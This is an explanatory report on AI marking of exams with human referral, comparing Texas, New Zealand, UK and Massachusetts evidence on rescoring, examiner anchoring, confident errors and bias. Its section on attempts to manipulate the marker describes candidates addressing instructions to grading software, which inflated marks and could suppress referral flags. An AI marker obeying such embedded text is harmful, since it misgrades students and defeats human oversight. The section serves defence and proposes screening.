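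### What re-marking shows

A district or parent can ask for a person to mark a response again. According to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), this costs $50 unless the mark changes, and the mark cannot go down. Dallas submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025, and 35 per cent received higher marks. Across Texas, marks had changed on 28 per cent of about 21,600 submitted tests by late July.

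Requests then nearly tripled, Menchaca reported for the Texas Tribune in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) repeats the Tribune's figures of 64,489 requests in spring 2026 and more than 13,300 higher reading scores, or about 21 per cent of requests. The Tribune gives 2,758 requests for the whole state in spring 2024, but Dallas alone reported submitting more than 4,600 answers that year, so the Tribune and Dallas must count differently.

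The 2026 result does not show that the engine marks worse than people. People had originally marked 42 per cent of the scores that rose, although they mark only about a quarter of responses. This may be because referral sends them the hardest responses. The published figures also do not give the engine's share of the requests.

Ordinary disagreement between markers could also produce many of the increases. In spring 2024, two people gave different marks for ideas on 31 to 40 per cent of randomly chosen essays. If half of those second marks were higher, a new reading would raise the mark on 16 to 20 per cent of essays, even if the engine was not at fault. Districts also choose the responses most likely to gain marks. The ban on lowering marks protects students, but it means the results don't show whether the first marks were too harsh or merely inconsistent.

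That argument persuaded a Texas court in July 2025, when districts lost a case that included complaints about the engine. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that re-marking shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to dismiss. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests, and 85 per cent received higher scores. Nearly 40 per cent rose by at least four points out of ten. Across the state, scores rose on about 70 per cent of the third-grade tests submitted. Random disagreement would not normally produce so many large increases, even among carefully chosen tests. The automatic zeros are one possible cause, since they were most common in third grade the year before, but the published evidence does not show whether they caused the increases.

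These changes affect schools as well as students, because Texas uses the results to give each school a grade from A to F. The Austin Chronicle reported that re-marking raised the scores of 38 schools in the Arlington district in December 2025. Another exercise raised five districts' ratings, but the Texas Tribune reported that it concerned typed numbers, words and short phrases that the engine had not marked.

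### Disclosure, evidence and boundary cases

Texas gave schools little warning of its move to automated marking. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), officials first mentioned their interest to legislators in August 2022, announced the change in autumn 2023 and released the details that December, when it took effect. Some educators said the decision surprised them. Since spring 2026, districts have been able to download their students' written responses, according to the Texas Education Agency (2025), which should help them decide which scores to challenge.

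NZQA had an outside review of its own model before using it live, and published a second one afterwards. This is better practice, but neither review evaluates the commercial model that gave the live marks in 2025. The reviews also don't state how low confidence must be to trigger a flag or how close to the pass mark a script must be, and an outsider would need both details to judge the referral rule. Texas publishes its confidence cut-off and the number of referrals for each question.

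Texas has stronger data than New Zealand. Its random sample of more than 900,000 responses, some with two human marks, lets researchers answer questions they couldn't answer with New Zealand's chosen scripts. However, Cambium wrote the Texas study of its own engine, so the analysis is less independent than New Zealand's, and the study's detailed figures are from spring 2024. An outside team could learn more from the Texas data than from another review of New Zealand's current sample.

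New Zealand protects borderline students much better than Texas. Its examiners routinely read about 10,000 scripts near the expected pass mark, and students do not have to ask or pay. Texas relied on requests for re-marking until December 2025. At one Dallas high school, for example, re-marking turned seven students' fails in English into passes, but the principal doubted that many parents there would risk $50 on a request.

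Texas now automatically sends essays to people for re-marking when a student is one point below the next performance level. *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that a new state law, House Bill 8, requires this from the 2027–28 school year, and that the state education agency chose to start early. This is somewhat fairer than relying on districts to request corrections, since some lack the money and staff to do so.

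A one-point margin is narrow, though. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and human markers differed by at least two points for ideas alone on 7 to 13 per cent of essays. A marking error could therefore leave a student two points below a boundary and outside the range for an automatic check. A wider margin would require more checks in Texas than in New Zealand, because STAAR has several performance levels and more students would fall near a boundary.

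## What examiners do with referred responses

In New Zealand and Texas, examiners mark referred work without seeing the machine's mark. A board could instead show examiners the machine's mark and ask whether it is right. The board also has to decide how many examiners read each response, whose mark counts, and whether one doubtful response sends the whole script to an examiner.

### Examiners' errors reduce the gain

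In the Stockholm test, the machine made 12 large errors in 180 answers. The system referred 29 answers at a threshold of 0.50, or 53 at 0.60. The number of large errors left after examiners have marked the referred answers is

final errors = errors among accepted marks + (referred answers × examiners' error rate).

| Examiners' rate of large errors on referred answers | Final errors at 0.50 | Final errors at 0.60 |
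|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 (1.7%) | 1.0 (0.6%) |
| 5% | 4.5 (2.5%) | 3.7 (2.0%) |
| 15% | 7.4 (4.1%) | 9.0 (5.0%) |
| 31% | 12.0 (6.7%) | 17.4 (9.7%) |

Referral at a threshold of 0.50 gains nothing if examiners make large errors on 31 per cent of the referred answers, because the machine's error rate on them was no higher. A board that assumes examiners are always right may also choose the wrong threshold. A threshold of 0.60 looks much safer on that assumption, but it leaves more large errors than 0.50 if examiners make them 15 per cent of the time. It refers 24 more answers, on which the machine made only two large errors and examiners would make between three and four. Examiners may well find those 24 easier than the first 29, so a board should measure their error rate separately at each level of confidence.

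The Stockholm test could not measure examiners' errors, because its benchmark was the teacher's own mark. Other evidence is mixed on how well people mark responses that are hard for machines. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) compared AI markers with two experts on answers from about 800 school students to two biology questions. The AI markers agreed less with the main expert on answers of middling quality than on other answers, but the second expert's agreement with the main expert did not drop. In Texas, however, people agreed with each other less often on low-confidence answers than on randomly chosen ones.

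### Whether a visible mark influences examiners

Examiners tend to move towards a colleague's mark if they can see it. Ofqual describes Murphy's 1979 experiment and Vidal Rodeiro's 2007 study of GCSEs in English and classical Greek. In the 2007 study, second marks differed from the first by 0.67 marks on average when examiners could see the original marking, and by about two marks when they could not.

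*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether it matters if the visible mark comes from a machine. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the rest that an AI system had.

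When the student deserved 8, teachers' own marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark if a mark of 5 was attributed to a colleague, and about 1.6 points if it was attributed to AI. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label widened the gap by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the student deserved 2, the gap was about 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, which was no clear difference.

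The AI label had a modest effect. It is more worrying that both groups stayed so far from a mark they could have worked out from the list. Every group saw a mark, so the experiment cannot show how much of this gap came from seeing the 5. Each teacher also marked only one exercise, and real responses do not come with a list of what is correct.

In a randomised trial in a large undergraduate course, described in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants could change an AI system's judgements about whether an essay met each criterion. They found it easy to correct the system when it wrongly marked something as missing, but harder to notice when it wrongly marked something as present. The Greek teachers could see the error and had to decide whether to overrule it, whereas the assistants had to find it first. Review could therefore miss both harsh and generous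 errors. According to the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them*, the assistants agreed with 88 per cent of the system's judgements. That could reflect either good machine marking or too much trust in it.

Reviewers often change machine marks. Tutors in *PyEvalAI* (2025) changed 95 of 277 marks (34 per cent), and instructors in *CoGrader* (2025) changed about 64 per cent of the AI's scores and comments combined. But a reviewer who changes a mark may still have been influenced by it, for example when they raise a 5 to a 6 for work that deserves an 8.

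Seeing a machine's mark can also help examiners. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), experts' average QWK rose from 0.71 to 0.77 when they saw a language model's scores and explanations. The model alone scored 0.73, so the experts were not merely copying it. But averaging the model's score with one an expert gave without seeing it might have worked just as well, because independent errors partly cancel.

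Research on radiologists supports keeping the two judgements separate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. An earlier version of the paper concluded that, unless people can correct these mistakes, each case should usually go to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI.

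*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. This could matter most near a grade boundary, where a board refers many responses even though the AI's confidence is high. If a board does use review, it should at least hide the confidence score from examiners.

Explanations need similar caution, because Raikote and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model predicted marks well but often wrote unreliable or invented feedback. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a registered experiment from autumn 2025, compares teachers who see no AI mark, an AI mark, or an AI mark with an explanation. An exam board needs this comparison, but the registration describes only the design.

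### Blind marking or review near the pass mark

Dong and Darr suggest that New Zealand could replace blind marking near the pass mark with human review of the machine's marks, because human and machine marks already agree closely.

Ofqual's 2015 experiment, in which review beat a single blind re-mark, lends this some support. The blind re-mark did worst on the paper with the longest answers, and examiners rated review as the most workable method under tight deadlines. Both findings are relevant to New Zealand's test, which consists of extended writing and needs quick results. However, Ofqual's reviewers could see another examiner's annotations as well as the marks, whereas a machine mark alone does not show where the candidate earned credit.

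The case for blind marking is stronger near the pass mark. New Zealand's machine marks slightly more harshly than its examiners, and the Greek teachers left harsh marks unchanged more often when they thought a machine had given them. Suppose the pass mark is 20, the machine gives 18, and an examiner marking blind would give 21. A reviewer who sees the machine's mark and moves only halfway from it to 21 gives 19.5, and the candidate fails. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between AI and human totals on handwritten university exams, but advises against replacing instructors for students near grade boundaries.

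Review would also weaken the evidence behind the proposal. If examiners can see the machine's marks, their agreement with it will probably rise even if the machine has not improved. NZQA retrains its model on examiners' marks, so the model could also relearn some of its own errors.

NZQA could settle the question by randomly assigning 1,000 borderline scripts to blind marking or review, then comparing the results with a senior panel's marks. Until then, a safer compromise is for examiners to submit a blind mark before seeing the machine's, although this would save little or no time. They could then correct anything they had overlooked, and the board would keep both their original and revised marks.

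### Whose mark stands

The best rule depends on why the board referred the response.

| Reason for referral | Who marks it | Mark that counts | When a senior examiner decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | One examiner, blind | The examiner's | The gap from the machine's mark could change the grade |
| Near a grade boundary | One examiner, blind, or two if the stakes justify it | The average of the blind marks, including the machine's if it is accurate enough | The marks put the candidate in different grades |
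| Illegible, off-topic or manipulative | One examiner, who knows the reason | The examiner's | The mark scheme does not cover the case |

An invented example shows why low-confidence and borderline responses need different rules. By Benton's rule of thumb, an examiner's errors on a 20-mark essay have a standard deviation of about 2.4 marks. Suppose the machine's errors on low-confidence essays have a standard deviation of 4. If the errors are independent, averaging the two marks gives a standard deviation of √(2.4² + 4²) / 2 ≈ 2.3, barely better than the examiner's mark alone. If the machine is as accurate as an examiner on borderline essays, averaging reduces the standard deviation to 1.7, the same as using two examiners.

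Once an examiner has marked a low-confidence response, the board should use the examiner's mark, even if it differs only slightly from the machine's. In its 2015 experiment, Ofqual tested a rule for reviews similar to keeping the machine's mark whenever the examiner's is within tolerance of it. The rule moved marks further from the true score, and a tolerance of three marks did worse than a tolerance of two.

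Sending every response with a large gap in marks to a senior examiner would be expensive. In the Stockholm test, the machine and the teacher differed by at least two marks on nine of the 29 referred answers. At that rate, an exam with 100,000 responses would produce about 5,000 such gaps. The board can reduce the expense by sending only the responses where the gap could affect a grade. The senior examiner should not know which mark came from the machine, given the effect of the AI label in the Greek experiment.

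Using two examiners makes marking moderately more accurate. In Ofqual's experiment, when two examiners marked blind and then discussed their marks, 86 per cent of scripts ended up within two marks of the true score, compared with 74 per cent for the original marks. The advantage over ordinary review was only about five or six percentage points, and discussion took about six minutes per script. No examiner found it difficult in general to reach agreement, but one warned that a forceful colleague could have too much influence.

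### One response or the whole script

Referring a whole script because of one doubtful response sends examiners nearly every script when scripts contain many responses. If 16 per cent of responses are marked with low confidence, independently of one another, about 97 per cent of scripts with 20 responses will contain at least one (1 − 0.84^20). For scripts with three essays, the figure is 41 per cent.

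Sending single responses also suits the way examiners work. Ofqual's *Review of Literature on Item-level Marking Research* (2014) found that examiners who mark large batches of one question are more reliable than those who mark whole scripts, because they get to know the mark scheme and the range of answers. Examiners marking whole scripts may also make up for a generous mark by marking a later answer more strictly, which is unfair if the later answer deserves credit.

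A whole script should still go to an examiner if it has a problem that probably affects every response, such as unreadable handwriting, pages in the wrong order or a suspected attempt to manipulate the software.

### The Jisc trial

Jisc, which provides technology services to UK colleges and universities, began a year-long trial of AI marking and feedback in 2025. Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* reports that 38 institutions took part. They used specialist tools such as Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic, and some tried general chatbots. The trial's main rule was that a person had to oversee all AI marking and feedback.

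Early findings published in May 2026 suggest that keeping a human in the loop was harder than it sounded. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a risk of "unintentional steering", where the AI's feedback influences educators who should be judging it critically. Another risk is that educators glance at the work and the feedback, then click "next". Jisc does not put this down simply to laziness, since institutions adopt AI to reduce workload and an educator who checks everything carefully may save no time.

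Jisc recommends "dual marking", in which educators read the work and make notes before they see the AI's feedback. They concentrate on overall quality, while the AI checks the criteria in detail and drafts the feedback. Jisc says this can still save time, but Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026) reports that AI marking may not save academics time in the long run. Tom Moule, Jisc's senior AI specialist, told the magazine that the benefit may instead be richer and quicker feedback for the same effort. In the undergraduate trial described above, assistants likewise took about as long with AI as without it but wrote better feedback.

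Jisc drew its findings from community sessions, feedback forms and conversations, so they don't measure how common the problems it identifies are. Its warning about time matters less for referral than for a system where someone checks every mark, because referral saves time on the responses that nobody reads. But showing examiners the machine's mark may not make the referred responses much quicker to mark.

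### Keeping examiners' sense of the standard

Examiners who see only referred responses may lose their sense of the ordinary standard of work. Ofqual's review found some evidence that examiners marking all the scripts from one school stretch their marks to fill the scale, raising marks for weak work and lowering them for strong work. Marking only referred responses could have a similar effect. If most are middling, as the biology study suggests they might be, an examiner may start treating the best of them as excellent.

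Mixing in routine responses should help, although the evidence is indirect. Examiners should not know which responses are routine. In the earlier example with 100,000 responses, examiners mark 17,680 before the board refers candidates near the pass mark. If routine responses make up a fifth of this first queue and seeds a twentieth, examiners need to read about 23,600 responses. The 1,500 random checks can count towards the routine share, which leaves about 4,400 extra readings, or 146 hours at two minutes each.

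The seeds should include both ordinary responses and hard ones whose marks a senior panel has agreed. If examiners are reviewing machine marks, the board can attach a deliberately wrong mark to some seeds and count how often examiners leave it unchanged. It can also warn examiners that the machine makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an experiment outside marking in which 93 per cent of people who were warned reported noticing errors, compared with 82 per cent of those who were not.

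### The next generation of examiners

If examiners read only 30 per cent of responses, England's 73,000 examiner contracts could fall to about 22,000 at the same workload per contract. Boards would then have fewer people to choose senior examiners from. New examiners would also start on the hardest responses, without first learning the standard on easier ones. Williamson warns that expertise could be lost. This effect has not been measured, but it would be slow to reverse. Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial 'not looking to replace humans'* quotes a related fear about the Jisc trial, "the devaluation of marking as a core element of our work".

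A board can limit the loss by keeping more examiners and giving each a smaller allocation, with enough routine work for new examiners to learn from. This costs more, because the board must train and standardise people who then mark relatively little. It also gives the board extra examiners to call on if it has to stop using the machine halfway through marking and have people mark the other 70 per cent of responses.

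## How automated marking with referral goes wrong

Examiners can correct only the errors they see, and referral mainly sends them responses that the system marked with low confidence. The most dangerous failure is therefore a wrong mark with a high confidence score. This can have many causes, including a misread minus sign or a software update.

### Confident errors

The same model usually produces both the mark and the confidence score from the same text, so when it misreads a response, it can give the wrong mark as high a confidence score as it would have given the right one. According to *CHiL(L)Grader*, language models fine-tuned for marking gave confidence scores near 0.99 even to wrong marks. Rescaling the scores does not separate these wrong marks from right marks with the same scores.

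Marking a response again with the same model, or with a different one, may not reveal that the first mark was wrong. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a study published in May 2026 in which three leading models marked the same undergraduate essays on different occasions. The models gave the same or similar marks each time, and their marks were much closer to each other's than to the examiners'. Agreement between repeated runs, or between the three models, would therefore have suggested high confidence in marks that differed from the examiners'.

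Examiners can estimate how common confident errors are by blind marking a random sample of accepted responses, but they will miss most of the errors themselves. In the running example, 28 of the 700 accepted marks are wrong. If examiners check 70 of them, they will probably find about three errors and leave about 25. To find the rest, the board has to work out why those three marks were wrong. If the machine misunderstood an abbreviation, for instance, the board can search all the accepted responses for it and have examiners mark those. If the errors have no common cause and are too frequent, examiners may have to mark every response to the question.

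The board should also confirm that the examiner and the machine marked the same text. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) compared a fine-tuned language model's ratings with the official low, medium or high bands for 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English-language test. Only two essays were two bands apart, and in both cases the official band was low and the model's was high. Both essays read as competent work, and both stop mid-sentence in the stored text. The human raters may have seen a different version, so these essays are weak evidence against the model.

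### Misread handwriting

Marking software can misread a student's answer and then correctly mark what it thinks the student wrote. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) had three models mark photographs of students' work on five questions from two university courses. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, made the right decision on 95 per cent of the marking criteria, and misreading caused 87 per cent of its errors.

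In one case a student uploaded a photograph sideways, and the model invented a correct answer that was not on the page and gave credit for it. A confidence score based on that transcription would probably have been high, because the invented answer was right. However, one of the criteria covered image quality, and the model's output for it noted that the photograph was sideways. A rule that referred every sideways or blurred image to a human examiner would have included this one, whatever its confidence score.

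Misreadings are easy to miss because most do not affect the mark. In *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models' transcriptions of 513 handwritten solutions to circuit problems with expert-corrected versions. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Model reading the page | Solutions with a misreading | Misreadings per solution | Share of misreadings that changed the marking | Resulting marking errors per 100 solutions |
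|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38% | 0.61 | 7.6% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 1.23 | 14.7% | 18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 2.05 | 17.9% | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 2.76 | 18.1% | 50 |

Newer models probably read better, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the Zurich thermodynamics exam suggest, but the table shows how much the choice of model can matter. Small slips, such as a misread character or a lost minus sign, did the most harm. They changed the marking about one time in five, while the rate for misread diagrams was usually below one in ten.

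Marking errors can give students too many marks or too few. Sun and colleagues found that misreadings mainly deprived students of marks they had earned. Levine and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash wrongly judged criteria as met 2.5 times as often as it wrongly judged them as unmet.

Sun and colleagues also tested a safeguard. After the first round of marking, a model used a list of typical mistakes to search for likely misreadings in every solution that had lost marks. It sent unclear cases to a teaching assistant, and software re-marked the rest. With GPT-5.1 reading the pages, exact agreement with the expert's deductions rose from 66.9 to 75.8 per cent, and the assistant marked only 4.4 per cent of solutions. But the safeguard did not recheck solutions with full marks, so a misreading that hid a student's mistake would have gone uncorrected.

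Candidates who check their own results can catch errors that lower their marks, but they have little reason to report errors in their favour. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) reports software that recognised about 98 per cent of handwritten answers. Three of 61 exams would have received a worse grade than they deserved, and the students caught all three. To find errors in candidates' favour, an exam board also needs people to compare a random sample of page images, including pages that earned full marks, with the transcriptions.

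### Unusual but correct answers

Mark schemes rarely list every valid answer. An examiner who finds a valid answer missing from the scheme can ask a senior examiner, who may amend the scheme for everyone. An automated marker may mark that answer wrong each time it appears.

Levine and colleagues found that when students gave rounded decimals where the model answer used exact fractions, the software sometimes converted between the two incorrectly and refused credit. Listing the alternative in the mark scheme does not always solve the problem. On one question the scheme accepted either a vector or its negative, but GPT-5.1 sometimes failed to recognise a correct negative. It wrongly marked a criterion as unmet in 12 per cent of its decisions on that question, compared with 1 per cent for each of the other two models.

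Referral catches some marking errors. An unfamiliar answer may lower the model's confidence, and a comparison with the candidate's other marks may flag a strong candidate who unexpectedly loses credit. But if the software converts a correct decimal wrongly, the answer looks like an ordinary mistake and may not be referred.

A quick check is to group the rejected responses by final answer and have a senior examiner read one from each of the largest groups. If 0.5 per cent of 100,000 candidates use a valid method that the scheme omits, the machine could wrongly fail 500 of them, and reading one of their responses could reveal the omission. The board must then amend the scheme and re-mark every affected response, including any that examiners rejected under the old version.

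### Marks drawn towards the middle

The Cambridge-led study used 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three British universities. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them out of 100. On average, every model gave several marks too few to essays that examiners had marked 75, and several too many to essays they had marked 50. The models agreed most closely with examiners in the upper 50s and low 60s.

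The AI matched the examiners' degree class for 63 per cent of essays from Cambridge, 53 per cent from Nottingham and 35 per cent from Manchester Metropolitan. The University of Cambridge summarises this as about half the time, which is the simple average of the three figures. But Manchester Metropolitan supplied 456 of the essays, and weighting by the number of essays gives about 44 per cent. The researchers suspect that the range of marks explains the gap between universities. Marks varied least at Cambridge and most at Manchester Metropolitan, and a marker that gives everyone a middling mark will match examiners more often where most of the work is middling.

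Newer models may do better, but software trained to minimise squared error has a built-in reason to avoid extreme marks. When the evidence in a response is weak, the safest guess is close to the average. Suppose true marks average 60, and the machine can predict half of their variance. Its marks will then follow this pattern:

average machine mark = 60 + 0.5 × (true mark − 60).

Essays that deserve 75 get 67.5 on average, and essays that deserve 50 get 55. The board could double each mark's distance from 60, but this would also double the random errors. If true marks have a standard deviation of 8, the typical error would rise from 5.7 marks to 8. The models in the Cambridge-led study were prompted rather than trained on marked essays, so their marks may bunch for a different reason.

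Confidence scores are unlikely to reveal this problem, since a model can give middling marks consistently. Referral near grade boundaries helps a little. If the board refers everything within three marks of 70, the usual boundary for a first-class mark, an essay that deserves 75 but gets 68 would go to an examiner.

A board can detect the problem by calculating the average difference between machine and benchmark marks at each benchmark level. A benchmark from a single examiner will exaggerate the problem, because the essays that examiner marks highest include some marked too generously. If the average mark were 60 and the reliability 0.80, essays that one examiner marked 75 would have an average true mark of 72, so even a perfect machine would appear three marks too harsh on them. Pooling several examiners' marks reduces this effect.

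A board that checks only the spread of total marks can also miss a narrower spread on individual criteria. In New Zealand, the machine's marks on individual criteria varied slightly less than the examiners', with an average standard deviation of 0.62 against 0.65. Yet the tables in the review by Dong and Darr show that its totals varied more, at 2.44 against 2.29, probably because it gave similar marks across criteria.

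### Reward for length and style

The models in the Cambridge-led study also gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider vocabulary or had more complex sentences, while examiners were less sensitive to these features. A machine that rewards length directly will overmark long, empty answers and undermark short, excellent ones. Confidence scores will catch few of these errors if the machine makes them consistently.

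A board can look for this by fitting a line to its benchmark data:

machine mark − benchmark mark = a + b × (words / 100).

An automated marker may favour longer responses. This can be tested by comparing the marks it gives to responses that have the same benchmark mark but different lengths. If it gives 0.4 extra marks per 100 words, a response gets two extra marks for being 500 words longer. This test fails if the benchmark examiners also favour length.

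Edited pairs avoid that problem. Someone rewrites real responses in plainer or wordier language without changing the content, and the machine marks both versions. If the mark scheme gives no credit for style, the two marks should match. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this kind of distortion in maths, programming and essays. It also cites research in which essay-scoring models detected clues to a writer's background from style alone. Removing candidates' names is therefore not enough to prevent unequal marking.

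### Unequal errors between groups

In the TOEFL study, a large recent example, Gayed tested the model on 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. The table compares two of these groups.

| | German speakers | Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|
| All essays: machine and official bands match | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Officially high essays that the machine put in the medium band | 14% | 48% |
| Officially medium essays that the machine put in another band | 36% | 8% |

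The machine marked down almost half of the best essays by Japanese speakers. A board that compared only overall agreement would miss this, because agreement was slightly higher for Japanese speakers. Within every official band, speakers of four European languages received marks that were on average 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than those of Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers, on a scale that runs up to 5.

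The mix of essays in the training data does not seem to explain the difference. Chinese speakers had written more of those essays than any other group, yet the model marked their work below the average for its band. Gayed offers two other explanations. European speakers' essays may have been better than others in the same broad band, in which case part of the gap is deserved. The model may also have responded to sentence structure, organisation or typical errors in ways the mark scheme did not intend. The raters' original half-point scores would help to separate these explanations, but the public data contain only the bands, whereas an exam board would have the finer marks.

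Referral can itself leave one group with more wrong marks than another, even when machine accuracy and the referral rate are the same for both. Suppose the machine gets 100 of 1,000 responses wrong in each of two groups, and the board refers 200 from each. If the referrals include 80 of the errors in one group but only 40 in the other, 20 wrong marks remain in the first group and 60 in the second, even if examiners make no mistakes. This difference appears only in the error rate among accepted marks. Dong and Darr compared agreement and average marks between groups in New Zealand, but not referral rates or the errors left after referral.

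Adding marks for everyone with a particular first language would be unfair to individuals, since many will have received the right mark. The board has to correct the automated marker, and examiners should mark the affected questions until it does.

### Attempts to manipulate the marker

Candidates who know that software will mark their work may write for it, for example by addressing text to it, copying out the question or padding an answer. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested the first tactic on essays from Estonia's national exam. Without protection against it, every essay's mark rose, by an average of nearly a quarter of the scale.

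Raikote and colleagues found that an insufficiently adapted automated marker gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that asked for them. Confidence-based referral may therefore not send such an answer to a human examiner.

In New Zealand, NZQA (2025) stated that such attempts do not affect its marking model "because it has been trained using human scoring". That reason is incomplete, since a language model trained on human marks can still respond to instructions. NZQA gave a better reason in the same letter, that the marker was a different kind of software from ChatGPT. A model that does not follow instructions cannot obey a candidate's, although padding or copied text might still raise the marks it gives.

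NZQA's statement covers only the marking model, whereas Dong and Darr's later warning is about the language model that sets the low-confidence flags. A candidate's text might not affect the mark but still suppress the flag that would have sent the response to an examiner. The reviewers think students are unlikely to know how the flags work, but a high-stakes exam should not depend on students not knowing this.

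Simple text-matching software can provide a second defence, because it does not follow instructions written in a response. It can measure how much of a response repeats itself or matches the question or mark scheme, and refer suspicious cases regardless of the language model's output. The board should test this screening on its own invented examples before each exam.

Some flagged text will be innocent, since a persuasive speech may be full of commands. The examiner should mark the response on its merits and leave any question of misconduct to a separate process.

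### New papers, new candidates and updated software

An automated marker that worked on last year's paper may not work on this year's. Gayed trained a model on two TOEFL essay topics, and it did about equally well on eight new ones, with a QWK between 0.68 and 0.73. But the fine-tuned models in *CHiL(L)Grader* did much worse on the final test than on the answers used to check them during development, with an average drop of 0.25, even within one data-mining course. GCSEs are probably closer to the data-mining course, because a subject exam asks about different content each time, whereas the TOEFL essays all asked for an argued opinion under the same mark scheme.

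Confidence scores can be inaccurate even when the marks are accurate. Raikote and colleagues calibrated their system on earlier years of the course, and its confidence was too high on the 2025 exam. The correction that confidence scores need can also differ greatly between subjects. In *CHiL(L)Grader*, the best value of T, the number that rescales confidence, was 0.34 for data-mining answers and 1.82 for engineering answers. For a yes-or-no decision, a raw confidence of 0.80 would become 0.98 with the first value and 0.68 with the second. At a threshold of 0.90, the board would accept the mark in the first case and refer the response in the second.

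A fall in referrals may mean that the machine's confidence scores have become too high. Before marking begins, examiners should mark a sample of this year's responses so that the board can recalibrate the scores. During marking, a random check of the machine's marks shows whether those with 90 per cent confidence are still right about 90 per cent of the time.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* reports a collapse in which the machine marked students' genuine attempts far too harshly. Testing only one prompt would not have revealed the problem. Because a new mark scheme also changes the prompt, a board should test several wordings each year. It should report the size of the errors and whether they are harsh or generous.

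Suppliers may change the model too. Gayed cites a 2024 study by Pack and colleagues in which the correlation between models' marks and human marks fell between two dates, possibly because of updates. The board should specify a fixed model version in its contract if it can, and have the software re-mark the same benchmark responses every day. A change in those marks shows that something in the system has changed. The software could still mark new questions badly while its benchmark marks stay the same, so the board also needs to check live responses.

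A model retrained only on examiners' corrections can lose its ability to mark ordinary work, because referred responses are an unusual selection. *CHiL(L)Grader* normally mixes older marked answers into each round of retraining. Without them, its QWK fell to 0.025, which is almost chance level. A retrained model should have to pass both the old benchmark and a new one before it marks live responses.

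### Faults that affect many scripts at once

In 2025 an AI system gave wrong marks to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in MCAS, the Massachusetts state school tests. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025) reports that the state education department blamed a temporary technical issue, but does not explain what the issue was.

A primary school teacher in Lowell discovered the problem in mid-July, after noticing that some marks in the preliminary results did not fit the students' essays. The state had released these results so that districts could report mistakes. A district official looked at three of the essays. One mark seemed to be wrong by one point and another by two, and the third essay had received 0 out of 7 but deserved 6. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state said the problem was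 resolved by early August, before families usually receive full reports in the autumn.

The article says the error affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be almost ten per district. The smaller average may be for a different unit, such as schools.

People also scored 10 per cent of the essays as a check on the machine, but a teacher raised the alarm. The check may have missed the fault because too few essays were affected to stand out. A random tenth would contain 75,000 essays, about 140 of them affected. If people and the machine normally differ by two or more points on 2 per cent of essays, the check would find 1,500 such differences even without the fault. Another 140 would raise the rate only to about 2.2 per cent.

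Comparing batches would make such a fault much easier to see. Suppose all 1,400 essays were in one batch of 5,000, and the fault changed each mark by at least two points. Large differences would then appear in about 29 per cent of that batch's checks, compared with 2 per cent elsewhere. The board should also compare the share of zeros in each batch, because a sudden rise may mean the software received blank or incomplete text.

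Confidence-based referral can help with some faults but not others, depending on where they occur. The confidence score may fall if part of an essay goes missing before marking, but it will still be high if the system later attaches a correct mark to the wrong candidate. To test every stage from the scan to the final result, a board can regularly send responses with known marks through the system. When one comes back with the wrong mark, the board should stop releasing results and re-mark everything processed since the last successful test. Correcting only the scripts that schools complain about would leave most affected candidates with the wrong marks.

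### Signs, checks and responses

| Failure | Visible sign | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error | Usually none | Blind marking of a random sample of accepted responses | Find the cause and re-mark every response that shares it |
| Misread handwriting | Blurred or sideways pages, or transcriptions that make little sense | Compare a random sample of page images with their transcriptions | Rescan the page or send it to an examiner |
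| Unusual correct answer | Many candidates, or strong ones, give the same rejected answer | A senior examiner reads the most common rejected answers | Amend the mark scheme and re-mark all affected responses |
| Marks drawn towards the middle | Few very high or very low marks | Compare the machine with a pooled benchmark at each mark level | Retrain the marker, and have examiners mark the question until it passes |
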